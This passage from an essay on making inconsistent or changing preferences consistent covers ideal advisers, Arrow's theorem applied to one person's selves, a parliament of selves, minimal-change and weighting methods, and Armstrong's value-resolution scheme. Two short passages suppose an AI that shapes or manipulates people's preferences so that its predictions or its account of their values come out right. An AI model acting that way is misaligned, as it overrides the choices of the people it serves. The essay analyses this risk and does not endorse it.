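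*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies differently. A philosopher who defines Nora's good as what Nora-Plus would want needs Nora-Plus to give a clear answer in every case. Someone who only wants to find out roughly what Nora values can accept an adviser who is sometimes wrong or undecided. This is a good reply for a trustee, who needs to do better than guesswork and doesn't need a definition, though it assumes there is something for the adviser to be roughly right about. That is plausible when Nora-Plus is estimating how lonely Nora would be abroad, but less so when two lives would each give Nora a different standard and there is no standpoint outside them for the estimate to approximate.

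In 2009 Sobel still thought the informed-desire account of well-being was the most plausible available, despite what he called numerous serious criticisms.

### Choices that change the chooser

Real people face Rosati's problem too. In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices lead to experiences that we can't understand beforehand and that change what we care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Introducing an interview with Paul, the physicist Sean Carroll gives marriage, graduate school and moving across the country as examples of such decisions.

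*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes cases in which a person will come to prefer whichever life she chooses, and others in which she will come to prefer the alternative. In a case of the second kind, marriage might give someone such high standards that her own marriage disappoints her, while staying single would leave her with more modest standards, by which being married looks better.

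Life abroad could teach Nora to value her independence, and life near her mother could teach her to value being close to family, so that she would be glad of whichever she chose. Or each life could leave her longing for what she had given up. In both cases, her preferences could be complete and transitive at every moment, but the preferences she would have in one life would conflict with those she would have in the other, even if she can predict both perfectly.

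She usually can't predict them, and Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that an AI couldn't do it for her either. He supposes that the AI works under ideal conditions and draws the right conclusion whenever the relevant data are available, but argues that in choices like Nora's the data often don't exist. Every choice and statement in her record comes from a person who has never lived abroad, so nobody has yet observed the preferences that living there would give her.

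Other people have moved abroad, and their experiences are some guide. De Font-Reaulx notes that Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band she has never heard by comparing her with other listeners, but he doubts that this would work for highly personal situations, where nobody else's circumstances are similar enough. The people who moved are also a biased sample, since those who expected to hate it mostly stayed at home, and their reports reflect preferences they acquired by moving. Still, for common choices such as having children, such reports could support a rough forecast, so it seems too strong to say in general that the data "do not exist". A forecast of how Nora would feel in each life wouldn't give a reason to judge by the standards of one life rather than the other, however many reports it drew on.

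An adviser may also look accurate because it has changed the person it advises. Villiger describes how a film service's predictions may improve if it keeps recommending the same kind of film, because people tend to grow fond of what they see often. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if we measure an AI only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell one that respects their choices from one that shapes what they want. If Nora would come to prefer whichever life she led, an adviser could choose her job by tossing a coin, and a year later she would agree that it had chosen well.

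## Several idealised versions of one person, and how to combine them

Living abroad would change what Nora values, and so would living near her mother. A trustee who wants to ask her idealised self about the jobs therefore has to decide which Nora to idealise. At 30 she may care most about her career, at 50 about her family and at 70 about her health, and these three Noras may still disagree even with full information. Sobel raised this "too many voices" objection against full-information theories in 1994.

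In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Muehlhauser and Williamson consider three obvious replies. We could listen to Nora at one age only, but any choice of age looks arbitrary. We could combine the advice of all the Noras, but then we need to know how much one Nora should give up for another. Or we could say that the Noras would all agree once informed, but Muehlhauser and Williamson think such agreement is unlikely and that the claim would need an argument. This last reply also appears in *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate about Sobel's article.

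*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests another way to reduce the number of judgements we have to combine. We would count only how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, and ignore how she would have felt about it had she never led it. So Nora abroad would judge life abroad, and Nora in her mother's town would judge life there. But if both were pleased with their lives, we would still have to work out which was more pleased.

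Nora could also have several idealised selves on a single day. Carlsmith points out that what someone ends up valuing may depend on the order in which she learns things, even if every version of her eventually learns the same things. Ordinary life often works like this. In Carlsmith's example, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is interested in cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her for her medical residency, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians.

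An ideal reasoner who updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, ends up with the same probabilities whatever order she receives the evidence in. Nobody has found a comparable rule for values. A novel about a lonely emigrant might affect how Nora interprets everything she later reads about living abroad, but have little effect if she reads it last. Ten such experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders.

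### Three Noras and a cycle

Suppose three versions of Nora learn everything relevant to her choice of job. One learns about the work first, one about the money and one about her family. All three end up with the same facts, but each still cares most about what she learned first.

Work-first Nora ranks the jobs by how interesting they are. Money-first Nora ranks them by how much she could save, and puts the job abroad last because rents there are high. Family-first Nora most wants to live in her mother's town. She thinks weekend visits from the city would be no substitute, so she ranks the other two jobs by how interesting they are.

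| Idealised self | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-first Nora | Abroad | City | Mother's town |
| Money-first Nora | City | Mother's town | Abroad |
| Family-first Nora | Mother's town | Abroad | City |

Each ranking is complete and transitive. But if the three Noras vote on each pair of jobs, abroad beats the city, the city beats her mother's town, and her mother's town beats abroad, each by two votes to one. The majority preferences form the same cycle that the actual Nora started with, because each of the three rankings comes from deleting a different link in that cycle.

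Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. Omar's cycle had four steps. If four idealised Omars each gave up a different step, each step would still have three supporters. If fifty idealised selves each gave up a different judgement in the series of fifty pains, each step would have 49. For any required majority short of unanimity, a long enough cycle can have that much support at every step.

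Counting only unanimous preferences prevents cycles, because each self's preferences are transitive. But the three Noras don't all agree about any pair of jobs, so all three remain unranked. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* accepts this kind of result and proposes that two lives are incomparable when some informed selves recommend one and some recommend the other. A set of utility functions could record Nora's position accurately, but it wouldn't rule out any of the jobs.

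The trustee could instead follow Work-first Nora alone. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but if what each idealised Nora would say counts as value data, it contradicts four of the six comparisons that the other two make. Every other ranking without ties also contradicts at least four of the nine comparisons that the three Noras make.

### Arrow's theorem within one person

A cleverer rule might combine the rankings without these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that any such rule has to give something up. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of selves, two or more, who each have a complete and transitive ranking. Then no rule for combining the rankings meets all five of these conditions:

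- The rule works for every combination of rankings that the selves might have.
- The combined ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If every self strictly prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- How the combined ranking orders two options depends only on how the selves rank those two. Arrow called this independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it differs from the rule of the same name in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, which concerned one person's choices from different menus.
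- No self is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

In *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019), Binder takes Arrow's framework, which was developed for societies, and applies it to a single person who has to form an overall preference from several identities that may conflict. Some of Arrow's conditions are more convincing than others when applied to one person.

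The unanimity condition carries over well. Two people may agree on a restaurant only because they have opposite tastes and opposite beliefs about what it is serving. The idealised Noras know the same facts, so they can't agree by mistake in this way.

It is less clear that the rule must work for every combination of rankings, because Nora's selves all develop from the same person. Binder keeps this condition at first, partly because a procedure should work for different people, and then examines what happens when a person's values overlap. Her overlap condition was inspired by one of Amartya Sen's, which requires that any three options include one that no self ranks first, one that none ranks second, or one that none ranks last. When this holds, majority voting on strict rankings can't produce a cycle.

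The three Noras break Sen's condition because each job comes first once, second once and third once. Suppose Family-first Nora decided that weekend visits from the city were worth having after all, and moved the city job up to second. Then none of the Noras would rank the city last, and the majority would put the city first, her mother's town second and abroad third. A little agreement between the versions can therefore be enough to give a transitive majority ranking, but full information and sound reasoning don't guarantee that agreement.

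Although dictatorship is unfair in a society, Nora wrongs nobody by listening only to her wisest self, if she has one. But Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that someone deciding whether to become a parent is deciding for all her past, present and future selves, and has something like a moral duty to give weight to each. Her future selves will live with the decision, and her past selves may have made sacrifices to get her where she is. It is less clear what Nora would owe Money-first Nora, who may never exist.

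Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the easiest condition to give up. The Borda count does so by giving points for each position in a ranking. With three jobs, a first place is worth two points and a second place one, so all three jobs score 3. Now suppose the trustee adds a part-time job in her mother's town that every Nora ranks just below the full-time job there. A first place is now worth three points, and the full-time job there wins with 6, ahead of the city with 5 and abroad with 4. Adding a job that no Nora would choose over the winner has broken the tie. The trustee could instead have made the job abroad win by adding a slightly worse job abroad.

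The Borda count has some appeal because an option's position in a ranking roughly indicates how strongly someone prefers it to the others. If she ranks many options between two jobs, she probably has a stronger preference between those jobs than if she ranks them side by side. But she may be nearly indifferent among all the options, so it would be better to measure the strength of her preferences directly.

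### Adding up strengths of preference

Suppose we could measure how much each Nora values each job on a common scale:

| Job | Work-first Nora | Money-first Nora | Family-first Nora | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| City | 5 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Mother's town | 4 | 5 | 10 | 19 |

The totals put her mother's town well ahead. Ranking by totals is always complete and transitive, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses more information than the rankings contain.

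However, it works only if the three scales have the same unit. The gambles each Nora would accept show how strong her preferences are compared with each other, but not with another Nora's. If we divide all of Family-first Nora's numbers by ten, they describe her just as well. The totals then become 9.2 for abroad, 11.1 for the city and 10 for her mother's town, so the city wins. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that this is the old problem of comparing different people's well-being, applied to one person at different times.

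One solution is to give each self's worst option a score of 0 and her best a score of 1. Nora's mother's town then beats the city by 1.67 points to 1.5. But suppose we add a job that Family-first Nora would loathe, worth −90 on her scale in the table, and that the other selves rank in the middle. Family-first Nora's scores for the original three jobs move closer together, to 1, 0.92 and 0.91, and the city wins, even though none of the selves feels differently about those jobs.

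Harsanyi proposed using *extended preferences*, which compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. Someone who could say whether she would rather be Work-first Nora in the city or Family-first Nora abroad could put both on one scale. But she would have to appreciate both outlooks and still have a standpoint of her own, and Rosati doubted that anyone could, for reasons Norlin describes. Different judges might also have different extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that combining these preferences leads to a new problem related to Arrow's theorem, and recommend looking for rules that give up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

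We could also look for something that all the Noras care about equally, such as avoiding an hour of toothache, and use it as the unit. This is more promising for versions of one person than for strangers. But if Family-first Nora would put up with twice as much toothache as Work-first Nora to get her favourite job, we can't tell from choices alone whether she cares twice as much about the job or half as much about toothache.

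### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Nora, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would form the parliament and vote on her choices and make deals with one another.

They argue that this answers the "too many voices" objection by providing a way to combine the voices. It also avoids two of Sobel's objections to the amnesia model, since no single Nora has to experience every life. They are less confident about his worry that an idealised self might wrongly conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. The parliament also introduces a weakness, because each member has experienced only some lives and may misjudge the rest.

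The ability to make deals is an advantage. If Family-first Nora cares most about the job and Money-first Nora cares most about whether to buy a flat, Money-first Nora can support Family-first Nora on the job in return for her support on the flat. They don't need a common scale, because each compares only her own gains and losses. But the terms of the deal will depend on what happens if they fail to agree.

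If the job is the only decision, the selves have nothing to trade, and voting brings back the cycle. Suppose the parliament votes on two jobs and then compares the winner with the third. Whichever job it holds back until the second vote will win, so the person who sets the agenda chooses Nora's job. Carlsmith complains that people who propose such parliaments rarely explain in detail how the parliaments would work. He doubts that we could identify the best voting rules without value judgements. But he adds that selves who disagree about the rules may still all reject one that would be terrible for everyone.

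The choice of members matters as much as the rules. Muehlhauser and Williamson warn that if most of the lives open to someone would drive her mad, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". Few people would object to excluding those members, but a trustee might also be tempted to exclude a Nora who had become a religious recluse. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows why such freedom is dangerous. Even if a researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences are combined, the theory typically makes no testable predictions unless she limits the number of selves. The trustee therefore has to decide who sits in the parliament before seeing how they would vote, as with the rule for errors in corrected coverage.

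Simulating Nora also raises a moral difficulty, because the simulations may need to be fairly accurate, and an accurate simulation of her might itself be someone whose interests matter.

Muehlhauser and Williamson claim only that they would know more about their own values if they knew the parliament's decision, not that the parliament defines what is good for a person. This seems right if ninety of a hundred Noras would choose the same job. If the vote split evenly three ways, the trustee would learn more from the split than from whichever job the procedure selected.

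### Letting the actual person choose

Under a 2022 proposal, the actual person decides which of her idealised selves to trust. Nora imagines them all and chooses one, and she should then do what that self would want her to do.

The main argument for the proposal is that all the idealised selves are fully informed and coherent, so none has a better claim to authority than the others. Nora could hardly work out the result of a vote among thousands of them. She might also feel no motivation to follow a decision that the selves supported for conflicting reasons. But people already ask themselves who they want to become, such as when they choose a role model or turn down a powerful job because of who they would have to become to succeed in it.

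It may seem odd to idealise Nora because she is confused and then let the confused Nora decide. The reply is that idealisation has already ruled out misinformed or incoherent advisers, so whichever self she picks will give her sound advice. But the proposal also requires Nora to make a definite choice. If she judges her selves by the jobs they put first, she prefers Work-first Nora to Money-first Nora, Money-first to Family-first, and Family-first to Work-first, which is her original cycle.

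Nora may do better by comparing the selves as people. She already wishes that pay mattered less to her, which is a reason to reject Money-first Nora. That leaves a choice between the job abroad and the one near her mother, and she formed her preference between those while she was frightened. Choosing again when she was calm might settle the matter. But a trustee who had to decide without asking her would have to guess her choice, and the guess might depend on which day the trustee imagined asking.

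### Whether the selves would agree

We wouldn't need any of these methods if Nora's idealised selves converged on the same ranking. *Against utilitarianism* observes that many of Campbell's replies to Sobel, Rosati and Loeb depend on the hope that idealised selves will converge. There is some reason to hope so, since disagreements that come from different beliefs about the jobs should disappear once everyone has the facts. But the three Noras agree about the facts and disagree about how much those facts matter.

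Experimenters could test for agreement by giving people the same facts and arguments in different orders and comparing their final rankings, just as the tester in Sobel's ice cream test varies the order of the flavours. Each person can hear an argument for the first time only once, so the experimenters would have to randomly assign different people to different orders. If 60% of people preferred a career abroad after one order and 40% did after another, order would clearly matter. If the percentages were the same, order might still matter, because it could push some people towards going abroad and equally many away from it.

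The experiments on inconsistent choices provide only a little evidence. In the retirement survey, reconsidering made the students' choices slightly more alike between sessions, but the students followed the same procedure both times. In the experiment on Savage's sure-thing principle, participants read an argument against the choice they had made, so the results don't show whether people who read both arguments in different orders would agree.

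A trend would be more informative. Suppose similar people reflected along different paths, and researchers measured how often they disagreed with each other after an hour, a month and a year. If disagreement kept falling towards zero, we could reasonably expect longer reflection to remove most of it. If it levelled off above zero, we should expect several idealised selves to remain. The researchers would also need to use hard comparisons, since agreement that all three jobs are better than being destitute is little evidence about which one Nora should take.

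Even complete agreement could have a bad cause. Carlsmith imagines an idea so seductive that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All his idealised selves would then agree, but he might still think they had gone wrong. Fully informed selves have all met the same ideas, so their agreement can't rule this out. Agreement among less informed versions of Nora would be better evidence, if they had read different books and talked to different people but already tended to choose the same job.

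## Methods for making inconsistent preferences consistent

Nora's idealised selves may never agree, and even a single idealised self may still have cyclic preferences. A trustee who has to act anyway needs a way to turn inconsistent preferences into a usable ranking. The trustee could change as few of Nora's preferences as possible, weight everything Nora values by its importance and add it up, or try to work out what Nora would have preferred without her mistakes. Whichever method she uses, the ranking will drop at least one of the three strict preferences in Nora's cycle.

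### Changing as few preferences as possible

niplav represents preferences as diagrams of arrows between options. In the diagram of a strict ranking, each option has an arrow to every option below it and none to the options above it. The distance between a ranking and someone's preferences is the number of arrows we would have to add or delete to turn one diagram into the other. niplav's method tries every strict ranking and returns those with the smallest distance.

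Suppose the options are a, b and c, and the person has said only that she prefers a to b. The method returns three rankings, with c at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. Each keeps her preference for a over b and adds the two missing comparisons, c with a and c with b. Her stated preferences are incomplete but contain no cycle, and the three rankings are the three ways to complete them.

niplav's larger example has seven options. Five of them form a cycle, from b to c to e to f to g and back to b. The person also prefers a to b and c to d. Of the 5,040 possible rankings, 49 tie for the fewest changes. Each deletes one arrow and adds fifteen. We can delete any of the five links in the cycle, and the remaining arrows then leave some options free to move. Deleting the arrow from b to c accounts for 29 of the 49 rankings, because it leaves a and d the most room.

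niplav asks whether adding a preference changes a person's views more than removing one, and a reader of niplav's first draft suggested counting a deletion as 1.5 times as bad as an addition. But this would make no difference to the result. A strict ranking of seven options always has 21 arrows, so if we start with seven arrows and delete one, we have to add fifteen, and if we delete two, we have to add sixteen. The ranking with the fewest changes is always the one with the fewest deletions, whatever the relative cost. To get a different answer, we would have to make some preferences more costly to delete than others.

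niplav's later essay, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the average number of tied rankings across all possible diagrams. The figures for six and seven options come from random samples.

| Options | Possible rankings | Average number tied for fewest changes | Diagrams with a single best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.9 | 16% |
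| 5 | 120 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 | 720 | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 36.4 | 4% |

niplav had thought the average more likely to fall than to rise as options were added. In one respect the method does become more selective, since it leaves 44% of the possible rankings with three options but less than 1% with seven. But a trustee needs one ranking, and 36 is further from one than 2.6 is. The averages also give every possible diagram equal weight. Most people's preferences are probably more orderly than a random set of arrows, so the table doesn't tell us how many ties to expect for a real person.

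The search is slow because the number of rankings grows quickly with the number of options. Twenty options have about 2.4 billion billion rankings, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 77 years. A cleverer search can help in many cases, but niplav proves that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give us fast solutions to a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof uses Slater's problem, a special case of niplav's problem that was already known to be NP-hard. In Slater's problem, someone has strictly compared every pair of options, and we look for the ranking that reverses the fewest of her preferences.

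A faster alternative is HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2011. It treats each arrow as evidence that one option is a point better than another, then finds the scores that fit these differences with the smallest sum of squared errors. It always gives a single ranking, though sometimes with ties. Omar's cycle of four lives ran from acting to baking, carpentry, medicine and back to acting. HodgeRank gives all four lives the same score, which contradicts all his preferences. niplav's method contradicts only one of them, but it leaves four rankings tied for best.

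### Firm preferences and the number of cycles

Changing as few preferences as possible can also remove the one that matters most to someone. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to both juice and milk, and both juice and milk to tea. Her preference for tea over coffee is part of two cycles. Deleting it removes both cycles, while keeping it requires deleting two other preferences. niplav's method therefore ranks coffee above tea, even if her preference for tea over coffee is the one she is surest of.

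A natural requirement is that a method preserve whatever is already consistent. If someone has consistent preferences about fruit and about dairy products but not about food in general, the method shouldn't change her views about fruit. niplav proves that, for some diagrams, the number of rankings a method must return to preserve each consistent group of preferences in at least one of them grows exponentially with the number of options.

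The method does guarantee something weaker. If a person prefers every option in one group to every option outside it, the method ranks the whole group above the rest. So however we break the cycle among Nora's three jobs, a fourth job she likes less than all three will rank below them.

Preferences over risky options are harder to make consistent. niplav found no satisfactory method, because diagrams simple enough to repair can't represent common inconsistencies such as the Allais paradox.

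### Giving each preference a weight

We can protect firm preferences by weighting each preference by its firmness, then deleting the set with the smallest total weight whose removal makes the rest consistent. Suppose Omar's preference for A over B has a weight of 5, B over C has 4, C over D has 3, and D over A has 1. We would delete only his preference for D over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C, D.

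| Ranking, best first | Preference it contradicts | Weight lost |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D over A | 1 |
| D, A, B, C | C over D | 3 |
| C, D, A, B | B over C | 4 |
| B, C, D, A | A over B | 5 |

Every other strict ranking contradicts at least two of the preferences and so loses at least 4. We therefore delete the lightest preference, D over A, which leaves a single ranking with acting at the top.

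The result depends on where the weights come from. They might be the number of times Omar has expressed each preference. But he may rarely mention that he would rather be a doctor than an actor, and still be willing to sacrifice more for that preference than for any of the others. If the weights measure sacrifice instead, they might be 1, 3, 4 and 5 in the order above. We would then delete A over B, and acting would fall from first place to last, even though Omar's preferences and the method have not changed.

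To break a single cycle of preferences, we need to know only which preference has the smallest weight. When cycles overlap, we also have to add weights together. Suppose two cycles share a preference for tea over coffee, which has a weight of 5, and the other four preferences in those cycles have a weight of 3 each. We can break both cycles by deleting the shared preference, which removes a weight of 5, or by deleting one other preference from each cycle, which removes a total weight of 6. We therefore delete the shared preference, even though it has the largest weight. This is right only if two preferences of weight 3 matter more than one of weight 5, and it is hard to say what would make this true.

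The fitting method also matters. If we take Omar's original weights to mean how much better he thinks one life is than another, HodgeRank gives acting 2.5 points, baking 0.75, medicine 0.25 and carpentry 0. This contradicts two of his preferences, carpentry over medicine and medicine over acting, although contradicting one would have been enough. HodgeRank shares the misfit equally among all four comparisons, at 3.25 points each, which is more than the 3 points by which Omar preferred carpentry to medicine.

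### Using how often people choose each option

Economists have often measured inconsistency without trying to repair it. In 1973 Sydney Afriat asked how much we would have to shrink a consumer's budgets before her purchases stopped contradicting each other. In 1985 Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed finding the largest set of a person's choices that fits a single ranking. Their method gives us both the number of inconsistent choices and a ranking.

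Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose counting swaps. We take a possible ranking and, for each choice the person made, count the available options that rank above the one she chose. The count is 0 if she chose the best available option. We multiply each count by how often she made that choice, add up the results, and look for the ranking with the lowest total.

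Suppose Maya's canteen serves soup, pie and salad. On five days when all three were available, she chose soup three times and pie twice. On five days when the soup had run out, she chose pie twice and salad three times. Houtman and Maks's method ranks soup first, then salad, then pie, because this means discarding only four of her ten choices, while putting pie above salad would mean discarding at least five. Counting swaps, which are the available dishes ranked above the one she chose, puts pie second instead. The ranking with salad second has 6 swaps, because on two of the days when Maya chose pie, both soup and salad were available and ranked above it. The ranking with pie second has only 5.

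Apesteguia and Ballester think the size of a mistake should matter, because choosing the worst of ten options departs more seriously from a ranking than choosing the second best. If a diner's mistakes are slips of attention that are equally likely to land on any dish, the number of better dishes they passed over seems less relevant.

They also prove that almost every set of data has a unique best ranking. But the proof assumes that frequencies can take any value, so exact ties almost never occur. If Nora has made each of her three comparisons once, the frequencies are equal and three rankings tie. Omar's choices would have a unique best ranking if he had made them 5, 4, 3 and 1 times, and the method would discard the same preference as before.

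Frequencies are better justified than most alternatives, because Apesteguia and Ballester show when using them as weights is reliable. Suppose a person has a true ranking but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose also that, for any two options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that include both. Many models of random error meet this condition. If the data include every possible menu, counting swaps then recovers her true ranking.

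The condition fails when people overlook good options, because an option they rarely notice will look like one they don't want. It also fails when a mistake is a habit. If someone smokes every day and regrets it every day, most of her recorded choices will be ones she regrets. Lu and Netzer extend the method to consumers choosing quantities of goods, and likewise find that the condition holds in some models of imperfect choice but not in others. For Nora, it is unclear whether there is a true ranking to recover.

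All these methods keep transitivity and completeness and give up strict coverage. They achieve corrected coverage only if we have reason to think the preferences they discard are mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester give such a reason for random slips, but the ease of deleting a preference isn't in itself a reason to think it is a mistake.

### Leaving some options unranked

We can avoid some of these choices by giving up completeness. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. According to Apesteguia and Ballester, this can't produce a cycle if the data include every possible menu. Suppose that Nora, offered all three jobs at once, takes the one abroad. Then the job abroad ranks above the city job, and the city job above the one near her mother. The job abroad and the one near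 her mother are unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. This ranking has no cycle, but it still isn't transitive, because transitivity would require the job abroad to rank above the one near her mother.

Hiroki Nishimura's *transitive core*, published in 2018, keeps transitivity. It starts with someone who has compared every pair, and asks how two options do against every other option. As Apesteguia and Ballester describe it, x ranks at least as high as y if two things are true of every option z:

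- if y is at least as good as z, so is x;
- if z is at least as good as x, it is also at least as good as y.

This works very well for Luce's coffee drinker. Suppose she can taste a difference only between cups more than fifty places apart. She then prefers the first cup to the fifty-second, but is indifferent between the second and the fifty-second. The first cup does better than the second in that comparison and no worse in any other, so it ranks higher. The same reasoning applies to every pair of cups, so the method produces the sensible ranking from least to most sweet, and its definition uses no numbers or thresholds.

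For Nora, however, the transitive core leaves all three jobs unranked. The job abroad can't rank above the city job, because the city job beats the one near her mother and the job abroad doesn't. The other comparisons fail in the same way. Nishimura's method can use the coffee drinker's other preferences to find the small differences that her indifference hides, but Nora's other preferences are just the rest of the cycle. The method also doesn't account for how often a person makes each choice, so it can rank two options in the opposite order from a count of swaps.

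### Adding up what a person values

The methods described so far can use only comparisons and choices, so they ignore Nora's wish that pay mattered less to her. Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong proposed a method that uses almost any kind of data on what people value.

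An AI would list the statements about value that a person might agree with, and give each one a *weight* for how strongly she holds it. It would also estimate each statement's *endorsement* of various goals, which is positive if the statement supports a goal and negative if it opposes it. To find how much a goal matters, the AI would multiply each statement's weight by its endorsement of that goal and add up the results.

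Armstrong's example is someone who likes eating bacon but wants to stay slim. Suppose that "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 0.6, "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 0.5, and each preference carries full endorsement of its own goal.

| How often Sam eats bacon | Bacon goal | Slimness goal | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| At weekends | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

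The AI would help Sam to eat bacon at weekends. This compromise satisfies both of his values fairly well, so the AI doesn't have to decide which one is mistaken.

Now suppose Sam also says, "I'm not worried about my weight," with a weight of 0.3. This statement opposes the slimness goal and reduces its weight to 0.2, so eating bacon every day ranks highest. If the statement had a weight of 0.8, simple addition would give slimness a negative weight, and the AI would try to make Sam fat. Armstrong prevents this by not letting opposition push a goal's weight below zero. Sam would count as wanting to be fat only if another statement endorsed it.

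Nora's cycle doesn't arise in this method, because the AI gives a weight to each of her reasons (interesting work, pay and time with her mother) and uses all of them to calculate a total for every job. Her wish about pay lowers the weight of pay, which counts against the city job. Ranking the jobs by their totals makes the ranking transitive and complete, but it must contradict at least one of her three comparisons. Her comparisons might even serve only as evidence of how much she cares about each reason.

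The totals also depend on the scale we use for each goal, as with the scores of the several Noras. Armstrong leaves this problem aside.

### Opinions a person hasn't formed yet

Sam has never thought about liposuction, so none of his present values settles whether he should have it. Armstrong suggests using the opinions Sam would form. Sam will oppose liposuction if someone describes it to him as a way for lazy people to cheat, and favour it if someone describes it as a way for efficient people to get results. The AI would estimate how strongly Sam would come to object in each possible future, then average these estimates, weighting each by the probability of that future. It would give less weight to opinions he would form only much later.

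The AI must leave out futures in which Sam never considers the question, since he forms no opinion on it. It must also leave out futures in which it has manipulated him, or it could choose the answer it wanted and then get Sam to agree. Armstrong wants to count only futures in which Sam's values develop "naturally", but admits that he hasn't worked out how to define them. The method depends on that definition, since a friend might give Sam either description of liposuction.

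Looking ahead also helps correct mistakes. Sam may want to be slim only because he thinks it will make him healthier or more popular. The AI could consider a future in which he is slim but no healthier, and another in which he is healthier without losing weight. If he would be disappointed in the first and pleased in the second, the AI would give health a high weight and slimness a low one.

Armstrong also wants the AI to anticipate changes of heart. Sam may see himself as disciplined enough to overcome his weakness for bacon, when in fact he will find dieting miserable, give up, and come to accept himself as he is. The AI would then give slimness a low weight from the start. This is reasonable if giving up would teach Sam that slimness didn't matter to him. But people also persuade themselves that they never wanted what they failed to get, and the AI would make the same forecast in either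 case. In the second case, Sam may have wanted the AI to support his diet rather than treat his resolution as a passing phase.

### An adequate result and an elegant one

Armstrong thinks people have tried to resolve human values too elegantly. Some theories, such as the view that only pleasure and pain matter, cover every decision but ignore most of what people care about. Other work is careful but covers very little, like the many papers on whether to divert a runaway trolley. He aims only for an adequate result, meaning one that avoids outcomes the person would now consider disastrous and gives each of her strongly held values a strong influence unless her other values oppose it.

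This justifies much arbitrariness. If many ways of combining Sam's values would give him a decent life, we needn't prove one of them correct. Armstrong also warns against giving too much weight to philosophical consistency, or to procedures like CEV, because a tidier result is more likely to leave out something important. The standard is less helpful for Nora. None of her three jobs would be a disaster, and each has a strong value in its favour, so an adequate method could recommend any of them.

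In *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019), Armstrong applied a later version of the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins. The robot's preferences are incomplete and partly contradictory. It dislikes each step an egg takes along the belt, but has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg anywhere else. To put everything on one scale, the method gives egg positions on the belt the same average score as egg positions elsewhere. As a result, an egg at the start of the belt scores higher than an egg on the floor, although nothing in the robot's preferences supports this.

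Armstrong admits that these scores look wrong. In his example, the robot also has a meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter, which removes the scores for the belt. But a person with the same gap might have no such meta-preference, and then her complete ranking would include comparisons that came only from a default in the method.

### Values about other values

Meta-preferences can change the weights of other values. For example, Sam may believe that all ways of improving the human body are fine, which lowers the weight of any objection he has to liposuction. If two values each affect the other's weight, we can't work out either weight until we know the other.

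Armstrong's solution is to put the values in some order, adjust each one using only the values before it, and average the results over all possible orders. Suppose Sam wants to live by firm rules, with a weight of 0.6, and also wants to live spontaneously, with a weight of 0.4, and each wish fully opposes the other. If we start with rules, their weight stays at 0.6 and the weight of spontaneity falls to zero. If we start with spontaneity, its weight stays at 0.4 and the weight of rules falls to 0.2. The average weights are 0.4 for rules and 0.2 for spontaneity.

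People may also have views about the method itself, and Armstrong would let these change how it works. But some values concern the result the method produces, and he found three kinds that it can't handle well.

Some people want their ethics to be simple. For someone who thinks that only total well-being matters, a theory that is 99.99% about total well-being and 0.01% about something else may be much worse than the pure version. A weighted sum almost always contains a little of everything, so it can't satisfy her.

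Others want to agree with the AI's account of their values. Suppose Sam is equally likely to end up objecting strongly to liposuction or not objecting at all. The AI takes the average and records a moderate objection, which Sam won't have in either future. If the AI also gives weight to his wish to agree with its account, it has a reason to manipulate him into holding the moderate view.

Some people don't like being told what they want. Whatever values the AI attributes to such a person, she will say it has got them wrong. If her objection counts as value data, no model she sees can satisfy strict coverage, even if her other preferences are consistent. Armstrong suggests ignoring her objection if it would be equally strong whatever the AI told her, and trying to reduce it if some answers would annoy her less than others.

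Armstrong's method, like minimal change, keeps transitivity and completeness but gives up strict coverage. It improves on minimal change by taking account of many more kinds of data and by letting a value that loses out still affect the result. But a value doesn't have to be a mistake for the method to set it aside. Sam's wish to be slim, for example, has less influence in a model where he is unworried about his weight, even though nobody has shown that the wish was an error.

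### Treating inconsistencies as mistakes

Many behavioural economists practise preference purification. They try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, using her actual choices and a psychological theory of how people make mistakes.

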